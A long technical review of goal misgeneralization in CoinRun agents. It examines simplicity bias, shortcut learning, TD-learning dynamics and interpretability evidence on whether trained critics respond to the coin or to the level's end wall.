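The calculations above took the strengths of the coin and the level end as given, and the stronger feature got more of the credit. In a real agent, those strengths depend on the images and the network. Many researchers expect the simpler feature to have the advantage, which they call simplicity bias, and people often assume that the level end is simpler than the coin. There are reasonable arguments on both sides, and current theory can predict which feature will get more credit only after someone has measured which is easier to learn.

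### Predictivity and availability

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, distinguished two reasons why a network might rely on a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer, which in their two-class problems is the probability that the feature's sign matches the label. Availability, as in the two-weight critic, is how easily a network can extract the feature. The coin and the level end are equally predictive in ordinary CoinRun levels, so a consistent preference for one of them would have to come from availability.

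Hermann and colleagues generated inputs of 100 numbers from two underlying features and varied availability by amplifying one feature's contribution. When both features matched the label 90% of the time, the networks relied on the amplified feature more than an optimal classifier would. With enough amplification, they did this even when it was the less predictive feature, and the bias was stronger in deeper networks. In another experiment, each image showed a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, relied more on whichever object covered more pixels.

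Linear models showed little of this bias. This doesn't contradict the result for the two-weight critic, because Hermann and colleagues' two features sometimes disagreed, while the critic's never did. With enough disagreements, the data determine both weights of a linear model.

Researchers agree less on what makes a feature available. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, reviewed the competing definitions of a simple feature and found no consensus. One defines simplicity by the number of parameters a network needs to compute the feature, and another by how well a linear classifier can read the feature from an untrained network. Paren expects most of these measures to agree outside specially constructed problems.

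Paren's experiments also show that the bias depends on the architecture. The task was to learn whether a hidden subset of the input bits contained an odd number of ones. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, handled noisy features better than multilayer perceptrons (stacks of fully connected layers) but handled complex features worse. CoinRun critics use convolutional networks, which Paren didn't test.

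### Simplicity as description length

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, give simplicity a measurable meaning by treating learning as compression. Suppose someone has the inputs of a dataset and needs the labels. A sender could transmit a model that predicts the labels, followed by whatever extra information is needed to recover them exactly. A complex model takes more bits to send but can save bits on the labels. For N examples, the best model p is the one that minimizes

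L(p) + N × D(p)

Here L(p) is the description length of the model p in bits. D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that result from using p's predictions instead of the true probabilities.

Marty and colleagues apply the formula to classifiers, but it can be adapted to critics. If we treat the critic's output as the centre of a bell curve of fixed width, D(p) is proportional to the average squared difference between that output and the true value. Two critics that agree on every training state therefore have the same D(p).

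Suppose the level-end critic takes 300 bits to describe and the coin critic 400. If the level-end critic's predictions were slightly worse, adding 0.01 bits per example to its total, the coin critic would become the better choice after 10,000 examples. But in ordinary CoinRun levels both critics can predict perfectly, so the totals stay at 300 and 400 however many levels the agent plays. More data of the same kind therefore doesn't change which critic is preferred, and the same would be true if the coin critic had the shorter description.

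Training on more levels can still rule out memorization, which may be the shortest description of a small dataset. The critic that memorized how many steps were left in 100 levels is a likely example.

The description length depends on the learner as well as the feature. Marty and colleagues estimate it from how quickly a network learns to use the feature, so a feature that takes few examples to learn has a short description. They randomly shuffle all the other features, train networks on larger and larger datasets, and add up the excess loss on new examples until the networks stop improving.

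They tested the theory on images of handwritten digits, which networks had to classify as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour also predicted the answer, though less reliably than its shape. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, and networks trained on many relied on shape. In other tests, the networks moved from shape to a watermark that was more predictive but harder to learn. Across all the variations, the correlation between the predicted and observed dataset sizes at which the networks switched features was 0.976.

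The switches were more gradual than the theory predicts. Marty and colleagues considered only candidate models that use separate sets of features, so their ideal learner switches completely from one feature to another, while real networks use a mixture for a time. This limitation matters for CoinRun, where the formula favours a critic that uses only the feature with the shorter description over one that uses both the coin and the level end, because using both requires two descriptions. Yet gradient descent put weight on both features in the two-weight critic. The formula therefore predicts which feature gets more weight better than it predicts whether the other gets any.

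### A theorem about an easier shortcut

Compression theory describes what a network should eventually learn. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) analysed how a network learns, using a small artificial problem. Each input is a list of d numbers, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone predicts the label, so the network has to combine them.

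The third number is a shortcut. It equals the label in most examples and has the opposite sign in a fraction λ of them, so λ corresponds to the separation rate in CoinRun. The other numbers are random noise. The network has two layers and learns by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights using small batches of examples.

Training goes through three phases:

- In a very short first phase, each hidden unit's weight on the shortcut comes to have the same sign as the unit's output weight, so the two weights reinforce each other.
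- The weights on the shortcut then grow exponentially. The weights for XOR grow too, but they get a much smaller initial push, by a factor of about √d. By the end of this phase, the network's predictions depend almost entirely on the shortcut.
- In the last and longest phase, the network classifies most examples correctly and with high confidence, which leaves little gradient for further learning, as in gradient starvation. The shortcut's growth slows, and XOR learning almost stops.

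The main theorem assumes that λ is much smaller than 1/log d and sets conditions on the network's width, learning rate, initial weights and batch size. With high probability, for a large constant C, the trained network's accuracy is then at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ on examples where the shortcut matches the label and at most d⁻ᶜ on examples where it doesn't. As d grows, these accuracies approach 100% and 0%. The network trains on about as many examples as it would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut.

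The condition on λ means the correlation must be nearly perfect. Examples in which the shortcut is wrong push its weights down. If such examples are common enough, those weights eventually shrink, and the network has a chance to learn XOR. This happened in simulations with larger values of λ, although the networks also kept the shortcut in a separate group of hidden units. In a simplified model of the third phase, the rate at which XOR catches up falls to zero as λ does.

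The theorem is evidence that networks learn the easier feature, whether it is the proxy or the true feature. It doesn't prove that they learn proxies instead of true features in general, because LaBonte and Muthukumar chose a problem in which the true feature is the harder one. If λ were exactly zero, the training data would be the same whether XOR or the third number caused the label. A network that relied on the third number would be using a proxy in the first case and the true feature in the second.

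The theorem is also about a classifier trained with logistic loss, whereas critics use squared error. The suppression might be stronger in a critic, because a feature that already predicts the whole reward blocks learning about the other. But the coin and the level end may be much closer in difficulty than XOR and a single number. Both are visible parts of the image, and neither requires the network to combine inputs that are useless on their own.

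### Which feature is simpler in CoinRun

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the level end was easier for their agents to learn than the coin. They expect learned proxies generally to be simpler than the intended goal, or denser, meaning that the agent encounters them more often. The agent reaches the coin and the level end once each per successful attempt, so the level end is no denser than the coin, but progress to the right is denser than both.

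*Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a forum post, argues informally that simplicity favours the level end. Just going to the end should take fewer parameters to specify than picking up the coin and going to the end, which leaves more parameters free to vary. More of the possible networks would then have the simpler goal, so training would be more likely to find one of them. With three parameters, for example, fixing one leaves a surface of solutions, while fixing two leaves only a line.

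The post reports no experiment, and its comparison leaves out the goal of just going to the coin, which is no more complicated than going to the end. The two-part goal corresponds to the coin-and-end critic. The coin critic and the level-end critic each need to recognize only one thing, so this argument doesn't favour either.

The coin has some advantages because it is small, looks much the same in every level and appears only near the reward. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so a few filters could be enough to detect the coin anywhere. The end wall is easier to confuse with other things, such as the crates and shorter walls along the way.

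The tall wall at the end of the level covers many more pixels than the coin, and in Hermann and colleagues' experiment the larger object had more influence. The end may also have an advantage because it is linked to progress through the level. Value rises as the agent moves right, so a critic that already tracked progress from other cues could treat the end as the last stage of it. This second advantage is hard to judge because a single image shows progress only indirectly.

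The layers that the critic shares with the policy may also favour the level end. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining can shorten a feature's description, because the network has already learned part of what the feature requires. Training the policy could similarly shorten the description of walls, since the policy must detect walls to time its jumps but can do well without detecting the coin.

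On balance, these considerations favour the level end, mainly because the wall is large and useful to the policy. But they are guesses, and researchers could measure which feature is simpler. Following Marty and colleagues' procedure, they could train one critic on levels where only the coin predicts reward and another on levels where only the level end does. The critic that needed fewer levels to learn would be using the simpler feature, at least for that network and image format.

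### Colour and shape in maze agents

Experiments with mazes show that such guesses can be unreliable. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random in each maze, then tested it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent generalized by colour rather than shape, going to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the line to get there.

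Brown and Young's maze agents usually relied more on shape than on colour, although colour seems simpler, since one pixel can show a colour but not a shape.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated the preference for the gem by training more than 1,000 agents. They found that the gem, whatever its colour, was easier to see than the line in the original mazes, because shrinking the image to the 64-by-64 pixels that the agent receives made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. In simplified mazes without this difference, most agents still chose the yellow gem over the red line. But when they replaced the red line with a green one, many agents chose the line.

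Their explanation is that the network receives each image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. Yellow is bright in both the red and the green grid, so an agent can find a yellow line using either, and its training reward is the same whichever it uses. An agent that uses the green grid will detect a green line but may miss a red one, and the reverse is true of an agent that uses the red grid.

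When 100 agents that were trained on black backgrounds and differed only in random seed had to choose between a red and a green line, they split roughly evenly. This choice explained about 56% of the variation in how strongly the same agents preferred the yellow gem to the red line. Much, but not all, of the apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore an arbitrary choice of colour channel.

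Brown and Young used larger images (128 by 128 pixels), and their red and blue objects each appeared in a single colour channel. These differences may help explain why shape mattered more in their mazes, but no experiment has isolated the cause. All three studies concern policies, but they suggest that for critics too, the relative availability of a coin and a wall could depend on details that people looking at the game would hardly notice, such as image size and colour encoding.

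### Features that a network holds but does not use

Even if the critic's output depends mainly on the level end, its hidden layers may still contain information about the coin. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found the same in image classifiers. They trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, varying how often waterbirds appeared on water and landbirds on land. They measured accuracy for each combination of bird and background and reported the lowest. They also tested the networks on the same kinds of birds on plain grey backgrounds.

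| Training images with a matching background | Lowest accuracy, natural backgrounds | Lowest accuracy, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network trained with bird and background perfectly correlated did badly when the two conflicted, but it recognized the birds about as well as the other networks did once the background was removed. All these networks had first learned from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, so they may have been able to recognize birds before the experiment began.

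Kirichenko and colleagues also trained networks without that head start. Each image had a simple digit, 0 or 1, in its top half and a more complex picture, the true feature, in its bottom half. The two halves always matched in training. When they conflicted in tests, the lowest group accuracy was 0%, so the networks relied on the digit.

The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the output of the last convolutional layer, using images whose top and bottom halves matched only half the time. It identified the bottom picture accurately when the choice was between 7 and 9 or between a coat and a dress, but did much less well with cars and trucks, where the gap in complexity was greatest. A simple proxy can therefore control a network's output without removing the true feature from its hidden layers, at least when the gap in complexity is not too large.

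Kirichenko and colleagues turned the finding into a method called deep feature reweighting, which retrains only the network's last layer, using balanced data. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested it on photographs of skin lesions. Coloured patches appeared in nearly half of the benign training images and in none of the malignant ones. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64% to 86%, but it lowered accuracy on benign lesions without a patch from 94% to 78%. The retrained layer still used some hidden units that responded to the patch when there was one and to the lesion otherwise, so the network still relied partly on the patches.

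Useful information can also disappear before the last layer. In *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024) got better results on several benchmarks by retraining a classifier on features selected from all layers.

For CoinRun, the choice of retraining data matters most. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) found that last-layer retraining works mainly because the new data are better balanced. Retraining on data with the same imbalance as the original set did not improve results. By the same logic, retraining a critic's last layer on additional ordinary CoinRun levels would not push it to rely on the coin instead of the level end.

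Researchers would need levels that separate the coin from the wall even to find out whether the hidden layers represent the coin. On ordinary levels, a linear classifier trained to detect the coin, known as a probe, could succeed by detecting the wall. Probes also have a simplicity bias. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) shows that probes favour the directions in which a layer's activity varies most, so a probe could overlook a faint coin signal beside a strong wall signal. Whitening, which rescales the activity so that it varies equally in all directions, reduces this bias.

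Even a successful probe wouldn't prove that the critic had learned about the coin. The policy might have contributed the information, or the random filters of an untrained network might already carry enough of it. Researchers could check the second possibility by probing an untrained copy. If the hidden layers clearly encode the coin, retraining the critic's last layer on separating levels might be enough to make its output depend on the coin.

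## Biases that come from predicting reward over time

Most of the evidence on simplicity bias comes from classifiers, which give each image a single label. A critic gives a graded estimate for every frame of a level, and its estimate for one frame forms part of the training target for the frame before. These differences affect which features help reduce the critic's loss and the order in which it learns them.

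### The coin explains only part of the value curve

With γ = 0.999, a reward of 10 and an agent that is certain to reach the coin, a state 200 steps from the coin has a value of about 8.2, and a state 40 steps away about 9.6. The correct value therefore rises throughout the level, but the coin is on screen only near the end.

Suppose every level lasts 500 steps and the coin is visible for the last 40. A critic that responded only to the coin would give the same output for the first 460 steps. The best constant output is about 7.7, which is 1.6 too high at the start and 1.9 too low just before the coin appears. This critic has about a quarter less squared error than one that gives the same output for the whole level. A critic that tracks progress through the level can eliminate the error entirely.

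Real levels differ in length, so progress is a less exact guide to how many steps remain. Suppose the cues suggest that 100 steps remain, and then the coin appears with only 40 to go. The estimate should rise from 9.06 to 9.62. Either the coin or the end of the level can account for this 0.56-point rise. If the agent also had a 10% chance of dying at the last obstacle, getting past it would add nearly another point, though the critic could learn that from the obstacle alone.

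In such a level, progress cues explain most of the curve, leaving only a late correction to be explained by the coin or the wall at the level's end. This favours position over both the coin and the wall, but doesn't favour the wall over the coin. A critic that relies on position will be wrong when someone moves the coin. The small correction also limits how strongly a critic needs to respond to the coin. Even a critic that attributes the whole correction to the coin could lower its output by only half a point when an experimenter deletes the coin, because no training frame shows that the value without a coin is 0.

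### Earlier cues can take credit from later ones

TD learning passes value backwards from the rewarded step, and this affects how cues that start at different times share the credit. Suppose an agent passes through two states on the way to a reward of 10. Cue A is visible in both states, and cue B only in the second. Ignoring discounting, the critic's outputs are w_A in the first state and w_A + w_B in the second, so the two TD errors are

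first state: (w_A + w_B) − w_A = w_B

second state: 10 − w_A − w_B

Both errors change A's weight, but only the second changes B's. Suppose earlier training has already given B the full 10 points when A is added. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights change as follows:

| Pass | Weight of A | Weight of B | Output in first state | Output in second state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
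| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| 2 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 3 | 8.75 | 5 | 8.75 | 13.75 |
| 4 | 9.38 | 3.13 | 9.38 | 12.5 |
| Limit | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

Cue A starts before cue B, which has already been trained to predict reward. A initially gains value because it leads to B. When both cues are present, their combined prediction is then too high, and the resulting error lowers both weights. A regains its lost weight in the first state, where it appears without B, but B never appears alone and eventually loses all its weight. If both cues had started together, B's earlier training would have blocked learning about A.

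Bootstrapping affects how the weights change during training but not their final values. A critic trained on full returns would reach the same weights, because A alone must predict 10 in the first state, which leaves nothing for B to add. With discounting, B would keep a small weight to account for the rise in value between A's appearance and B's.

This prediction came from Sutton and Barto's 1981 model, a forerunner of TD learning. Kehoe, Schreurs and Graham tested it on rabbits in *Temporal primacy overrides prior training in serial compound conditioning* (1987). The rabbits first learned to close their third eyelid in response to a half-second cue, either a tone or a flashing light, that ended with a shock near the eye. The experimenters then added a second cue that started two seconds before the shock. In the group where the new cue stayed on until the shock, responses to the old cue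 alone fell from about 77% of test trials to about 53%, even though the shock still followed the old cue in training.

The result only partly supports the model. The model predicted no such fall when the new cue ended a second before the old one began, but even with this gap, responses fell from 81% to about 40%. Kehoe and colleagues suggested that the animals' internal trace of the new cue outlasted the cue. The experiment also had no group that continued with the old cue alone, so the decline may have had other causes.

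Ludvig, Sutton and Kehoe (2012) stress in *Evaluating the TD model of classical conditioning* that it matters how a model represents a cue from moment to moment. A CoinRun critic that sees only the current frame has no memory trace, but the coin and the wall normally stay on screen until the agent touches the coin. This resembles conditioning with overlapping cues. According to *Further evidence for the role of temporal contiguity* (2023), the TD model predicts that timing affects overshadowing only if the cues start at different times and end together.

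The agent should see the coin slightly before the wall behind it at the end of the level, so the effect should favour the coin, but only weakly. Suppose the coin is visible alone for 3 frames and with the wall for 40, and both features are equally strong. If the critic starts from zero and learns from full returns, gradient descent first divides the credit almost equally between them. It then shifts the credit to the coin, but about 55 times more slowly than it fitted the total. Training for 200 million steps might be long enough for that shift, unless noise in the returns hides the small errors that drive it.

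Progress cues are available much earlier, many of them from the first frame. If they predict the remaining time well, they can receive credit that would otherwise go to the coin and the wall. The timing effect therefore adds to the advantage position already has from the shape of the value curve.

### What TD learning fits first

The order in which a critic learns different parts of the value curve also depends on the training target. Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call a value function smooth if its value in each state is close to its expected value in the next. They split the critic's error into components, each with a number μ that measures its smoothness. A component with μ = 1 is the same in every state, while one with μ = −1 switches sign at every step. For a critic that stores a separate value for each state,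 the error in a component after training time t is its initial size multiplied by

full returns: e^(−t)

one-step TD targets: e^(−t(1 − γμ))

Training on full returns corrects all components of the value error at the same rate. With one-step TD targets and γ = 0.999, the switching component shrinks at a rate of 1.999 and the constant component at a rate of 0.001. TD learning therefore corrects sharp differences between neighbouring states about 2,000 times faster than it corrects the overall level of the values.

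PPO is less extreme because its targets extend further ahead. Applying the same analysis to a mixed target gives a rate of (1 − γμ)/(1 − γλμ). At λ = 0.95, the two rates are about 1.03 and 0.02, a ratio of roughly 50. These figures only illustrate the tendency in CoinRun, because the theory assumes that transitions can be split into such components, which isn't possible for a one-way run through a level.

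The tendency is easy to see in CoinRun. Early in training, value is high only for frames close to the reward, where the coin and the wall are both on screen. Progress through the level explains this sudden rise poorly, so training favors learning about the two objects first. As value spreads back through the level, the curve becomes smoother and progress explains more of it. The early phase favors neither object, but it may fix how much the critic relies on each, since the two nearly always appear together in ordinary levels and later training on those levels does little to change the split.

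Neural networks have a bias in the opposite direction. They tend to give similar outputs for similar images, so they learn smooth functions most easily. With TD targets, the smooth parts of the value function appear late in training. Lyle and colleagues argue that the network meanwhile learns to treat states separately, which makes it generalize less well later.

They tested this by updating a network on one state at a time and measuring how its outputs for other states changed. A network that works like a lookup table changes only its output for the state it was trained on. On Atari games with frequent rewards, networks became more like lookup tables during training, while networks trained without any reward did not. The researchers also trained agents on ten levels of each Procgen game. Critics with their own networks, trained only on TD errors, behaved more like lookup tables than policies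 did, at least early in training.

Bengio, Pineau and Precup had already linked this behaviour to bootstrapping in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020). They trained critics on recorded games of Ms. Pac-Man with different values of λ. When λ was closer to 1, neighbouring frames produced more similar weight changes, so learning about one frame was more likely to help with the next. A PPO critic with λ = 0.95 should therefore memorize less than one trained on one-step targets.

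It's hard to say which feature this tension favours. Deleting the coin changes few pixels and deleting the wall changes many, so a network that strongly prefers smooth functions should respond more weakly to the coin. If TD learning weakens that preference, the critic could find small details such as the coin easier to use, but it could equally come to use the background details of particular levels. CoinRun gives only one reward per level, so the effect may be milder than in games with frequent rewards.

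### How a two-layer critic acquires a feature

The calculations for a lookup table don't cover how a network learns to represent a feature. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning*, prove results about this for a two-layer critic in an artificial environment with a fixed number of stages, H. At each stage the critic receives a list of d numbers, and its targets depend on an unknown combination of their squares and products, which it has to learn from TD targets.

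The first update with an informative target already moves the hidden layer towards the right combination. Li and colleagues compared this full update with one that changes only the output layer and keeps the hidden layer at its random starting weights. The full update moves the critic's output 2(d + 1) times as far in the right direction, or 22 times when d = 10.

In the second part of the analysis, only the last stage gives a reward. The critic for that stage can start learning at the first update, the critic for the stage before it at the second, and so on. With ten stages, the critic for the first stage receives a useful target only at the tenth update. The estimates from later stages are still inaccurate when the critics for earlier stages begin to learn from them, but they only need to be correlated with the right feature. The error after K updates shrinks exponentially with K/(Hd),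 apart from errors due to limited data and network size.

A critic can therefore learn a feature from a frame with no reward, provided the feature predicts the critic's own later estimates. Forty steps from the end of a CoinRun level, both the coin and the wall predict those estimates. The theory gives no reason to prefer either one, because the environment contains no competing cue that always accompanies the predictive feature.

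Li and colleagues' critic also differs from a CoinRun critic in two relevant ways. It uses a separate network for each stage, so features learned near the reward can't carry over to earlier frames as they can in a shared convolutional network. Its targets use the action with the highest estimated value, whereas PPO estimates the value of its current policy. The artificial environment requires this choice, because under random actions every state before the last stage has the same value and there would be no feature to learn.

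### What separate policies and critics represent

A policy and a critic may need different information from the same image. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) explains why with an imaginary assembly line, where an agent accepts or rejects one part at a time. To choose correctly, the policy only needs to know whether the current part is defective, but the critic needs to know how many parts are left, which differs between levels.

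CoinRun has the same asymmetry. An agent facing a crate should jump whether the level has 50 steps left or 400, but the value is about 9.5 in the first case and 6.7 in the second. Anything that helps identify the level or the agent's position in it can improve the critic's estimate without improving the choice of action.

Garcin and colleagues trained agents on all sixteen Procgen games, with 200 training levels per game. Some agents had a shared network for the policy and the critic, and others had two separate networks. After training, the researchers estimated how much information each network's hidden features carried about four quantities. For PPO, the separate networks differed from the shared one as follows:

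| Information in the hidden features | Separate policy | Separate critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The return that follows | +37% | +41% |
| The action taken between two successive frames | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames are successive | −96% | +324% |

The critic's features identified the level better and contained much more information about the order of frames, which a network would need to track progress. The separate critic kept 88% of the information about level identity available in the images, compared with 52% for the separate policy and 65% for the shared network.

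These figures support the idea that a critic benefits more than a policy from keeping level-specific and positional cues, but the two networks were also trained differently. The separate critics made nine passes over each batch of experience, while the separate policies made only one. More passes give a network more opportunity to memorize levels. When Garcin and colleagues used another algorithm, phasic policy gradient, in which the policy network also learns to predict values, that network kept 76% of the level information. They attribute the increase mainly to the additional weight updates. On a set of simulated control tasks, the two networks still specialized even though each made one pass, so unequal training is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

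The size of the effect in Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents is uncertain. Those agents trained on 100,000 levels, which are much harder to memorize than 200, and their policies and critics shared most of their layers. General signs of progress could still help the critic predict reward with any number of levels. The coin and the end wall appear in every level, so neither identifies a particular one. This bias therefore favours position over the coin without favouring the wall.

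Garcin and colleagues also found that agents with a separate critic collected frames that contained more information about value. In ordinary CoinRun levels, though, the coin is always at the end, so no change in behaviour can reveal whether the reward comes from the coin or from reaching the end.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these effects with a coin and a level end. An experimenter could train CoinRun critics that differ only in λ, or only in whether they share layers with the policy, then remove the coin, remove the wall or alter the cues to progress, and compare how much the critics' outputs change. All the critics could learn from the same recorded games so that the policy doesn't affect the comparison.

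## What CoinRun critics were found to respond to

Two studies of trained CoinRun critics seem to disagree about whether the critic responds to the coin. In 2020, Hilton and colleagues found a feature in their network that detected coins and raised the critic's output. In 2022, Langosco and colleagues found that a coin made no visible difference to their critic's output. Searches in December 2026 found no later measurement of a CoinRun critic's response to the coin.

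### The critic's output with and without a coin

Langosco and colleagues recorded their critic's output at different stages of a level, with and without a coin, and averaged the results (n = 950). The coin had no discernible effect on the output, which was highest at the end wall.

In a level without a coin, the agent can't earn any reward, so the correct value is 0 everywhere under any policy. The firmest conclusion from the test is therefore that a critic whose output is still highest at the end wall estimates value incorrectly.

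The measurements showed no coin effect, but they could have missed a small one. Suppose the outputs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point on the 10-point scale, and the 950 measurements divide evenly over five stages, half with a coin and half without. A difference at any one stage would then have to be about 0.28 points to be distinguishable from chance. In the earlier example where the end of a level came sooner than expected, the coin and the wall together had to account for a rise of 0.56 points. If the coin accounted for a tenth of that, or 0.06 points, the test would miss it. So the critic can't have depended mainly on the coin, but it may have responded to it slightly.

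Langosco and colleagues also made attribution maps, which show how much a slight change in each pixel would change the critic's output. The end wall stood out strongly in both ordinary and altered levels, while the coin, enemies and buzzsaws stood out occasionally. They concluded only that the wall seemed more important than the coin, and that the coin might still matter somewhat.

That caution is reasonable because these maps rely on the gradient, which describes the effect of tiny changes. If a coin detector is already fully active, dimming the coin a little changes nothing, though removing the coin might lower the output considerably. The researchers also ignored the sign of the attribution, which they found hard to interpret (buzzsaws sometimes seemed to raise the value). A strong response to the wall on the map therefore doesn't show that the wall raises the output. The measurements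 of the output itself are better evidence.

### Running through the end wall

In another test, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, and the policy took the agent through it in all 114 cases. They plotted the critic's output for only one episode, which they considered typical. In that episode, the output peaked before the agent passed the wall.

An agent that sought the states its critic valued most would have stopped at the wall. A PPO agent need not do this, because its policy chooses actions without using the critic's output. The policy and the critic can therefore learn different proxies from the same levels, even when they share most of their layers. Here the policy seems to have learned to keep moving right, and the critic to predict reward at the end of the level.

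*Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of this work, suggested that the policy ignored the coin because moving as far right as possible is a simple pattern of action. That explanation can't apply directly to the critic, which takes no actions. If the critic also assigns more value to the end of the level than to the coin, there must be a different explanation, such as the size of the wall or the usefulness of position for predicting value.

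The peak in the critic's output doesn't show whether the critic responded to the wall itself or to other signs that the level was nearly over. The output may have dropped beyond the wall because the images there were unfamiliar, since the agent had never seen that part of the game in training. Researchers could separate the effect of the wall from that of position by placing a full-height wall halfway through one level and removing the wall from the end of another.

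### A critic with a coin feature

Hilton and colleagues trained their agent for about 2 billion steps, ten times as long as Langosco and colleagues did. They used the original version of CoinRun, which paints two small squares in the corner of the image to show the agent's speed. The policy and the critic shared every layer except the last.

To find out what affected the critic, the researchers looked at the third of the network's five convolutional layers, where they could most easily recognize features that detected objects. Let a be the layer's activity for an image, and F the part of the network that turns this activity into a value. Their method, called integrated gradients, assigns each part of the activity a contribution:

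contribution = a × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

The multiplication is element by element. The integral averages the gradient as the activity increases from zero to its actual level, so a fully active detector's contribution still includes what it added along the way. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0), the difference between the critic's output and its output when the layer's activity is set to zero. The researchers then grouped the contributions into a few features and looked at the images that activated each one most.

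One feature responded strongly to coins, and coins usually contributed positively to the value. But the feature had a limited range. The agent is always in the centre of the image, and in training the coin was always ahead of it, so coins never appeared in the left half. When a test places the coin in the middle of a level and the agent runs past it, the coin moves into that half.

The false coin mentioned earlier, which raised the critic's output from 95% to 98% of the maximum, is more direct evidence that the coin feature affected the output. The rise was only 0.3 points out of 10, but it could have been at most 0.5. The researchers found the frame by searching for steps where events went much better or worse than the critic had predicted, so a coin's typical effect could be smaller. The false coin was also next to a wall, so the frame doesn't show how the critic would respond to a coin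 in the open.

Hilton and colleagues tested two other features by editing the network. After they removed the buzzsaw feature, the agent failed by hitting a buzzsaw in 12.76% of levels, up from 0.37%, while failures from other causes hardly changed. This shows that the method can identify features the network uses. They reported no such edit for the coin feature, and the failure rates measure the policy, so the edits don't show how much the critic's output depended on the coin.

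### Training on fewer levels

Hilton and colleagues trained 14 networks, two for each of seven different numbers of levels. The 100-level critic described earlier, whose output rose smoothly as it seemed to count the steps remaining, came from this series. Two researchers judged how many of each network's features were interpretable. A feature counted as interpretable if it consistently picked out the same kind of object and affected the value in a way that made sense. The table gives averages over the two networks for each number of levels and, for the features, over both researchers.

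| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

All the networks completed more than 99% of their training levels. Those trained on few levels did much worse on new ones, as one would expect if they had memorized their training levels.

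A similar pattern appears in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), where the value estimates of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost linearly with the number of steps taken. The critic could estimate the remaining time from images that didn't show how far away the end was, which is stronger evidence of memorization than the linear rise. The rise alone is weak evidence because correct values also rise almost linearly when γ = 0.999.

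Hilton and colleagues explained their results with the diversity hypothesis, which holds that a network usually develops interpretable features at a given level of abstraction, such as whole objects, if and only if its training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun arranges whole objects differently in each level, and the interpretable features the researchers found were object detectors. With too few arrangements, a network can memorize them instead of learning features that work on other levels. The researchers thought that varied data only tended to produce interpretable features, since a feature must also be useful for the task.

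The researchers called the hypothesis "highly unproven" and described flaws in their test. The two who rated the features for interpretability could partly guess how many levels a network had trained on, because a smoother value curve suggested fewer levels. They also stopped rating once they thought the trend was clear. Their judgements could differ widely. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%.

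If the hypothesis is right, it helps explain why a critic would have a coin detector. Ordinary CoinRun levels vary the scenery around the coin, which encourages a detector that works in many settings. But however much the scenery varies, the coin is always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues trained their critic on 100,000 levels, enough for Hilton and colleagues' networks to do almost as well on new levels as on old ones. Memorization of individual levels is therefore unlikely to explain why Langosco and colleagues' critic did not respond to the coin.

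### Hilton's criticisms of the 2021 analysis

Before the 2022 measurements, Langosco's group had applied Hilton and colleagues' tools to levels where the coin had been moved. In the original analysis, a single feature had responded to coins. On the altered levels, the group found several features that mixed coins with other things, such as buzzsaws or coloured ground, and the coin generally no longer contributed positively to the value. They called the feature results somewhat inconclusive. They also ran Hilton and colleagues' published agent on such levels, and the agent ignored the coin unless it happened to run into it. A network can therefore contain a coin feature even though its policy is to go to the end of the level.

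Hilton praised the experiments but raised several problems with the analysis of features:

- The network had trained on the original CoinRun, while the altered levels came from the Procgen version, which lacks the speed squares. The images were therefore unfamiliar in more ways than the position of the coin. The coin feature also responded to one of those squares when the agent was moving right at full speed, so their absence could have affected this very feature.
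- The group used the altered levels both to choose which features to examine and to measure their contributions. If the coin feature's contribution was smaller there, the procedure might have left it out altogether. Hilton suggested choosing the features on ordinary levels and then measuring them on altered ones.
- A smaller contribution from the coin could have two causes. The early layers might have detected the coin less well in its new position, or the later layers might have given it less weight.
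- The example images show only what activates a feature most. A feature that responds only slightly to coins can still have coins in most of its examples.
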